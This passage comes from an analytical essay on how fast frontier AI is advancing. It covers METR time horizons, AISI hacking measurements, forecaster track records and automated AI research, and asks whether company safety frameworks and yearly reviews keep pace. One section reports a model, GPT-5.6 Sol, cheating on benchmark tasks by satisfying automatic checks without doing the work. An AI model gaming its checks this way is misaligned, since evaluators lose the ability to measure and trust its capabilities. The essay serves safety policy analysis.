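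That is still a long time in hacking. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the time horizon grows 3.5-fold in eight and a half months and 5.9-fold in a year. Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones only two months after the 2026 edition appeared, so a minister relying on that edition would have had an outdated picture by April.

The report is more useful for questions that change slowly, such as which safeguards work and where experts disagree. It also looks further ahead than AISI's tests. The 2026 edition considers whether progress up to 2030 might slow, continue at its current rate or speed up, but it doesn't predict which.

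### From measurements to forecasts

AISI calls the trend curve it fits to past results "not a future prediction", and says the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It also makes forecasts, which it has repeatedly revised upwards this year, according to Thesis9. AISI sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

AISI would help companies and other governments more if it regularly published those forecasts with dates and probabilities. A company could compare them with its own expectations, and outsiders could later check their accuracy. Where AISI has had to keep raising its forecasts, readers could also see how much room to leave for surprises.

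The NCSC publishes more about the future. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* makes projections to 2028, and its *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

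These forecasts of attacks can help a hospital or an electricity company decide how urgently to replace old software, but an AI developer can't use them to predict when its next model will cross a threshold. A model crossing a threshold and a rise in attacks can also be far apart in time. Martin reported that large technology companies were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

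## What forecasters expected and how they did

In 2025, a company estimating how long it had to build its safeguards could extend a trend line, ask a panel of experts, or listen to the people who run AI companies. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts. Most of those about AI capabilities predicted slower progress than occurred, including some that critics had dismissed as hype.

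### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known trend line comes from METR. In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed measuring progress by time horizon, which the UK's AI Security Institute now also uses for hacking. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

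1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly uses experts' estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on time and tokens. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success at each task length.
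4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is only two hours, so a forecast has to specify the success rate.

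An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, not to how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often finish sooner.

### The newest measurement

The table shows how METR's estimate of the trend has changed. The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

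| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (range 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). When METR's first paper on task length came out 20 months earlier, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 50 minutes.

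The newest doubling time, about 110 days, is near the fast end of January's range for the trend since 2023. The 89-day figure covers a shorter period and fewer models, so a few unusual results could have affected it more.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same, but the new tasks made older models look weaker and recent ones stronger. The 3.6-month estimate is therefore uncertain by at least a fifth, which gives a range of roughly three to four and a half months.

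### Where the method strains

METR's measurements become less reliable as tasks get longer, because METR has few long tasks and often lacks good human timings for them. In January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted by Understanding AI). By May, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, and in November it added longer tasks.

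Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more than noise does. In June, METR could not produce a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks, for instance by satisfying the automatic check without doing the work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

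The doubling time is more dependable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises all the horizons by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

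A company can use the slope of the trend to work out how quickly its safety margin is shrinking, but it also needs the level to know how much margin it has left.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best models were already past 30 minutes.

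The hardest problem is that many important tasks have no answer a computer can check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that can write a week's worth of code may still be poor at choosing what to research next.

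### What the surveys expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in which year that would happen if it did.

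Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. The AI must be commercially available and must meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

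The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. But this definition of AGI is very demanding. An AI that outperformed nearly every programmer, lawyer and scientist but was mediocre at one office job would not qualify. AI could cross every capability threshold in the companies' frameworks years before it met this definition, so 2050 is a poor deadline for safeguards.

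Another question in the same survey was much closer to those thresholds. Respondents predicted when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80 percent success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's 80 percent figure for Claude Mythos Preview was already 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, which is five months at the newest pace and less than ten at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. For the median superforecaster to be right, progress would have had to slow below its long-run average almost immediately.

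### What Google DeepMind's founders expect

The leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates, partly because they mean different milestones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

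Shane Legg, another of the company's founders, uses a lower bar for AGI. His "minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. On 25 November 2026 he gave it a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

A system could meet Legg's definition without coming close to passing Hassabis's physics test, and neither definition requires it to beat the best professionals at an affordable price. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 could therefore come from different definitions. But the eight-hour question was precisely defined, and the experts still expected much slower progress than the trend implied, so definitions cannot explain the whole gap.

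Company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate, since predicting early dates attracts investors and staff, but they see models months before anyone else. Their past forecasts give some idea of whether the incentive to exaggerate or the early access matters more.

### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

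The table includes two other sources. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared earlier forecasts with the results of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her prediction for METR's time horizon only seven weeks after making it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
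| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| 50 percent time horizon | Cotra: 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters: 2.3 percent chance; experts: 8.6 percent | Achieved in July 2025 |
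| First solution to an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for the milestone was 2054, but AI reached it less than two years later. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

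In January, Cotra put the 80th percentile of her forecast at about 40 hours, leaving a one-in-five chance of a longer time horizon by the end of 2026. Models reached that length, about a working week, with more than a month to spare. A good forecaster should see that happen about one time in five, so this miss alone would prove little. But the survey results, the Olympiad forecasts and Todd's two largest misses were all off in the same direction.

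But they aren't independent, because many forecasters made the same mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. Cotra similarly started with the old trend's estimate of slightly less than 20 hours and raised it to 24 in case progress had become faster. In both cases the faster trend continued. Hedging between two trends is reasonable when the evidence is thin, but a company that does it will be late whenever the faster trend is right.

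Todd also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test. A score that rises from 2 to 4 percent would pass 60 percent with four more doublings, though the first rise may look negligible.

Most of the large misses in Todd's sample concern mathematics and programming, where developers can train models against answers a computer can check. Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been much. For a company worried about hacking, the mathematics forecasts are more relevant than the economic ones, because a computer can also check whether an attack works.

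### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By August it had settled five well-known predictions, and only one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The other four were too fast:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists.
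- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025.

The ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones, so its five cases can't show how accurate forecasters are in general. They do show that leaders often confuse what a model can do with how quickly people will use it. Amodei's forecast was wrong for the software industry but came true at his own company. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions that September, nine months after the forecast's deadline.

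More careful forecasters have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw good arguments that much more reinforcement learning might bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after GPT-5's release.

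AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers found extreme, predicted faster progress overall than has occurred but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its predicted pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

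### How long a hard test lasts

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly scores can rise even on a test designed to be hard for current models. It puts players in unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out the rules. When ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores rose more slowly on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, from 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra 18 months later.

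With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, almost 30 points more than it scored without that setup. The difference came from the software around the model, so a company that tests a model with a basic setup could badly underestimate what a skilled user would get out of it.

Models went from scoring near zero on ARC-AGI-3 to doing most of the test in eight months, so a score near zero gives a company little reason to think that it has years left.

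### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Progress could become faster than all these trends suggest if AI systems begin to do much of the research that improves them. The companies have published several figures on this, but the figures measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February |
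| METR, November 2026 | How fast Anthropic's models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3) |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Rise in its internal index of model capabilities | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Share of code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | About 88 percent |

Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work, and it doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose Claude did 26 percent of the research without taking up any staff time, and people did the other 74 percent as before. The company would then get through 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work. If the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, algorithms would improve only about 1.16 times as fast. The real effect is probably larger, because Claude also helps people with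 the work they still lead, but nobody could conclude from the figure alone that progress had doubled.

METR's estimate measures speed more directly, because it is about the models the research produces. But a faster pace can have other causes, such as more computing power. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits if AI caused 80 percent of one doubling in speed, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

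Because of this estimate, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved their dates only slightly earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of such a system before 2029. One assessment of one company therefore moved their forecasts by a year or more, even though METR's range runs from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

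By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements could both be true if AI is doing much of the work while the company's other sources of progress become harder to find, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu explained the gains but gave no measurement, so his remark is weaker evidence for a faster pace than the index is against one.

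### The case that real work is moving more slowly

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters rely too much on neat tasks. He compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in their own research and engineering. For the best models in September, the benchmarks implied an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours. The real-work data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

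Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15 percent of real tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed at 80 percent overall. On the earlier curve with k = 1, that cuts its 80 percent time horizon from h/4 to h/16. Impossible tasks could therefore make the horizon look four times shorter, but they would not explain a factor of 133. Some of the rest comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the gap with OpenAI's data was still 33-fold.

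Other evidence supports Naam's view of messy work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

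The benchmarks are still relevant to safety frameworks despite Naam's data. Routine work requires a model that succeeds nearly every time, but an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. For hacking, a company should worry about what a model can do at a low success rate, and the 50 percent time horizon is a better guide to that than the 80 percent one.

Progress on checkable tasks could slow as well. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it takes up a large share, that spending can't grow much faster than the total budget. By November the slowdown had not appeared in METR's results, though the prediction also covers 2027.

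### The range of paces to plan for

A company should test its framework against several rates of progress, because the evidence doesn't show which is right. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and shows when models would reach 2,000 hours, or about a working year, at each rate. That is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings.

| Pace | Doubling time | Growth per year | Models reach a working year |
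|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold | Around the end of 2029 |
| Newest trend continues | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Spring 2028 |
| Gradual acceleration | 3.6 months at first, then 10 percent shorter each time | Rising | Around the start of 2028 |
| Pace doubles | 1.8 months | 100-fold | Summer 2027 |

The dates are useful only for comparing the paces. Cotra, who raised her forecast for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours, warns that "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down" at that length, according to AI Productivity. People usually divide projects that long among a team, and a company can also divide them among many AI agents.

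The slowest pace is worth including because reinforcement learning may run into limits and because Google DeepMind's own index shows no acceleration. The fastest pace is less likely, but METR's range already allows for progress three times as fast as before October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A company that ignored the fastest pace would be making the same assumption as the forecasters who expected the faster trend after 2024 to fade.

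The pace of progress a company should assume also depends on the danger. For hacking and automated programming, where a computer can check the results, the newest trend is the sensible starting point, and the seven-month pace would be a lucky outcome. Slower progress is more plausible for abilities that depend on judgement, such as choosing research directions, but the measurements are much poorer, so a company should plan for a wider range of dates.

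## Whether the schedules fit the pace, and whether longer look-ahead would help

At the most recent pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold a year. Several companies and the main laws call for a yearly review of the safety framework. Whether that is often enough depends on how much models change between reviews and on what else can trigger one. People also disagree about whether companies should make commitments further ahead, mainly because they disagree about whether promises about models that don't exist yet can be useful.

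### How much models change between reviews

If a capability doubles every d months, then over a review interval of r months it grows by a factor of

2^(r/d).

A doubling time of four months means growth by a factor of 1.7 over three months, 2.8 over six, 8 over a year and about 33,000 over five years. The table gives the factors for the long-run doubling time of seven months, the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found in November, and a pace twice as fast as that.

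| Interval | Where it applies | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Naver's tests; default for internal-use summaries in California and New York | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | Microsoft's screening; longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports; Model Report updates under the EU Code | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | Framework reviews at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and G42, and under EU, California and New York rules | 3.3 | 10 | 102 |
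| About 20 months | Age of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework | 7.2 | 47 | 2,200 |
| 5 years | Britain's targets for 2030, set in 2025 | 380 | 104,000 | 11 billion |

The long-run figure has held up well. METR (2026) did not retest models from before 2023 on its newer tasks, but when it combined their old results with new results for later models, the doubling time was still 196 days. METR rounds this to seven months, which implies 3.3-fold yearly growth, but it is closer to six and a half months, which implies 3.6-fold. The newest figure is less certain. If the true doubling time is between 3 and 4.5 months, yearly growth could be from 6-fold to 16-fold.

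The 47-fold growth in the table roughly matches the actual rise, from tasks of about 50 minutes in March 2025 to tasks of about a working week this autumn. They match partly because METR estimated the 3.6-month doubling time from some of the same models.

The five-year figures are too large to mean much. Five years of growth from 40 hours leads to tasks that would take one person almost eight working years at the slow pace and about 2,000 working years at the newest pace, and nobody could test either. A government with targets for 2030 can't use these numbers to predict what AI will do by then, but they are a good reason to review the targets well before that date.

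The formula also shows how often reviews would have to happen to keep the amount of change between them constant. At the old pace, a yearly review allowed the time horizon to grow 3.3-fold. At the newest pace, the same growth takes

12 × 3.6/7 ≈ 6.2 months.

A yearly review that seemed about right in early 2025 would therefore have to become half-yearly, and quarterly if the pace doubled again.

The reviews can also be compared with OpenAI's own levels, which are less abstract than time horizons. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cyberattack in February 2026, and by early August it could not rule out the Critical level. If each level takes about six months, a framework could fall two levels behind between yearly reviews.

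### Why tenfold growth isn't tenfold danger

If a model's time horizon grows tenfold, the danger may grow much more than tenfold or hardly at all. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on the AI Security Institute's small test network, and the model has one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack in about 3 percent of attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). A modest improvement to 98 percent per step raises that to 52 percent, about 15 times as high.

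In other cases, the ability to do longer tasks may add very little risk. Someone trying to make a pathogen may lack laboratory skills or materials that computer work can't replace. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so a doubling of the time horizon in software doesn't mean it has doubled in biology. Results also vary within software. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company therefore needs to know which tasks a model can do as well as how long they are.

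Reviews can also happen between scheduled dates. Anthropic, for example, publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a Risk Report every three to six months is too slow for a company that releases a model every two months, but he found the schedule much more sensible after taking these analyses into account. At the newest pace, time horizons grow only about 1.5-fold in two months.

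That helps least with models a company uses only internally, since Anthropic has no deadline for deciding that such a model needs an analysis.

More frequent reviews also need tests that still work. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and doesn't attempt to cover every release. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A company that reviewed its framework every month might use the same results in several reviews.

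Testing and reporting every three to six months is workable if new models trigger extra reviews. A yearly review of the framework is too slow on its own, because a company may need new thresholds and safeguards well before the year is over.

### The case for firmer commitments

Some critics think the companies' main problem is overconfidence. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, assesses five frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. The three wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves.

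Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, improves the detector, and allows for the mines it will miss. They say companies do best at the first task and almost entirely neglect the third. Anthropic, for example, left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't understand the danger well enough, but the danger could still be large.

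They want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or fail to provide adequate safeguards. If these chances are a, b and c, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

If a company has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a danger, a 10 percent chance of missing it in testing, and a 10 percent chance of not having safeguards ready, the chance of at least one failure is about 27 percent. Perfect safeguards for every threshold would reduce this only to 19 percent, because the first two failures could still happen. With Astra, OpenAI had anticipated the danger and detected it, but did not have all the safeguards ready.

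None of the five frameworks included a process for producing such probabilities. Collman and colleagues write that NASA, by comparison, frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would consider stopping. They also criticise companies for treating test results as a measure of everything a model can do, even though a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

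Any probability a company published would be partly a guess. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold safety margin because it couldn't measure the margin, and a made-up probability could give the same false comfort. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should state its guess and revise it as it learns more. They are right when the decision is when to build a safeguard. Suppose building one early costs $20 million, and being caught without it would cost $200 million in paused work and delayed releases. Building early is worth the money if the chance of needing the safeguard is above 10 percent. The company doesn't have to know whether the chance is 30 or 60 percent, because it should start work in either case.

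The assessment is partly out of date, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced the framework versions it covers. The EU's code of practice now calls for companies to give forecasts with stated uncertainties, as the critics wanted. But Anthropic still publicly describes the risk from misaligned models in words such as "low".

Anthropic's 2023 policy also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training or delay a release. Of the five companies, only Anthropic had ever made such a promise, and it had removed the promise by March 2025. This was a serious loss for look-ahead, because a company that can afford to stop for six months needs less warning. Mowshowitz makes much the same point, and worries that a company that can't pause in practice won't even consider pausing.

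Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a system is safe and, in most cases, judges the argument itself. Under its old safety levels, outsiders could see what the company had agreed to do, and the company had to do it or admit that it hadn't. Readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments may not want OpenAI, Meta or xAI to have the same freedom. Mowshowitz also notes that nothing in the policy would automatically block a release after a poor result.

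Mowshowitz admits that the obvious alternative, having a government decide which arguments are good enough, has problems too. The government could use that power to pressure companies for other reasons.

### The case against detailed promises

The best answer to these critics comes from people who had to carry out the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Williams and Freund led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues that the old requirements helped safety when the company could meet them and harmed it when the company couldn't.

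Making models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons was difficult but possible. Staff in many departments had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a public goal made it easier to get their help. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without the policy.

The next level went badly. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without halting development or nearly halting it. Staff could try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that was enough. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew attention away from ordinary security work that would have protected the company against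 more kinds of attack.

A requirement that nobody can meet may also distort the tests. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious problem for longer look-ahead, because a distant threshold is useless if the company is afraid to say a model has reached it.

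Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion. Of the three options they compare, they prefer that Anthropic drop its commitment, say so openly, and publish more about its risks and plans. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed that pausing would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could also have kept the commitment and used the clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, but that would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk.

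Their support is qualified because Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest a few promises that it could keep regardless of what its competitors do, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a highly capable model. These would be fairly cheap and wouldn't depend on predicting what the model will be able to do.

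Recent events support Karnofsky's worry about distorted tests but cast doubt on his remedy. The halt that OpenAI's framework required at Critical may well have delayed the company's decision to declare Astra Critical. But Anthropic had removed most of the consequences of crossing its threshold for automated research, and it was still slow to say it had done so. Cotra concluded from METR's report on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic said so four days later, in a document for investors. Lighter consequences may make it easier for a company to be honest, but outside checks and legal duties to disclose risks probably matter at least as much.

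### The case for stronger institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the most important preparations happen outside AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence, so that an attack or accident does less damage.

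Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years if clinical trials take as long as they do now. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, rather than concluding, as some people do, that AI won't matter much. A government that took this approach to cyberattacks would worry less about when the next dangerous model will arrive and more about how quickly hospitals can repair their software.

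An advantage of resilience is that it doesn't require a precise forecast. A hospital that can restore its records within a day is better off whether the attacker uses this year's model, next year's, or no AI at all. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one company's safeguards can only delay misuse, and defenders have to prepare in the meantime.

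They are also sceptical that AI can already do open-ended research. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on this kind of work and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers. This fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

A slow spread of AI through the economy would be little protection against cyberattacks, because slow institutions hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital may need months to replace an old system, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that to break in. AI has also progressed fastest on tasks whose results computers can check, and hacking is one of them.

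Another reply concerns AI research itself. Some economists argue that even very capable AI researchers couldn't speed up progress much, because they would have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three stages:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. That work produces more research overall, as long as a shortage of computing power doesn't hold it back.
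3. More research produces better models.

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power would hold everything back. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson therefore now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

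This doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, who take automated research seriously and are mostly concerned with bottlenecks in the rest of society, but it makes their programme more urgent. If models improve faster but institutions don't speed up, governments have to start on resilience earlier. They also can't build it alone in a few months, so companies still need safeguards in the meantime.

### Which remedies would have helped with Astra

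Critics and supporters of the frameworks have proposed several ways to improve them, and the Astra dates show which ones would have helped. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had said that day it could not rule out Critical. The table shows how much earlier than that date each proposal could have prompted OpenAI to act.

| Remedy | When it could have applied | Time before the alarm |
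|---|---|---|
| Specify safeguards for Critical in the framework | 15 April 2025, with the current version | Almost 16 months |
| Review the framework when a model reaches High | February 2026 | At least 5 months |
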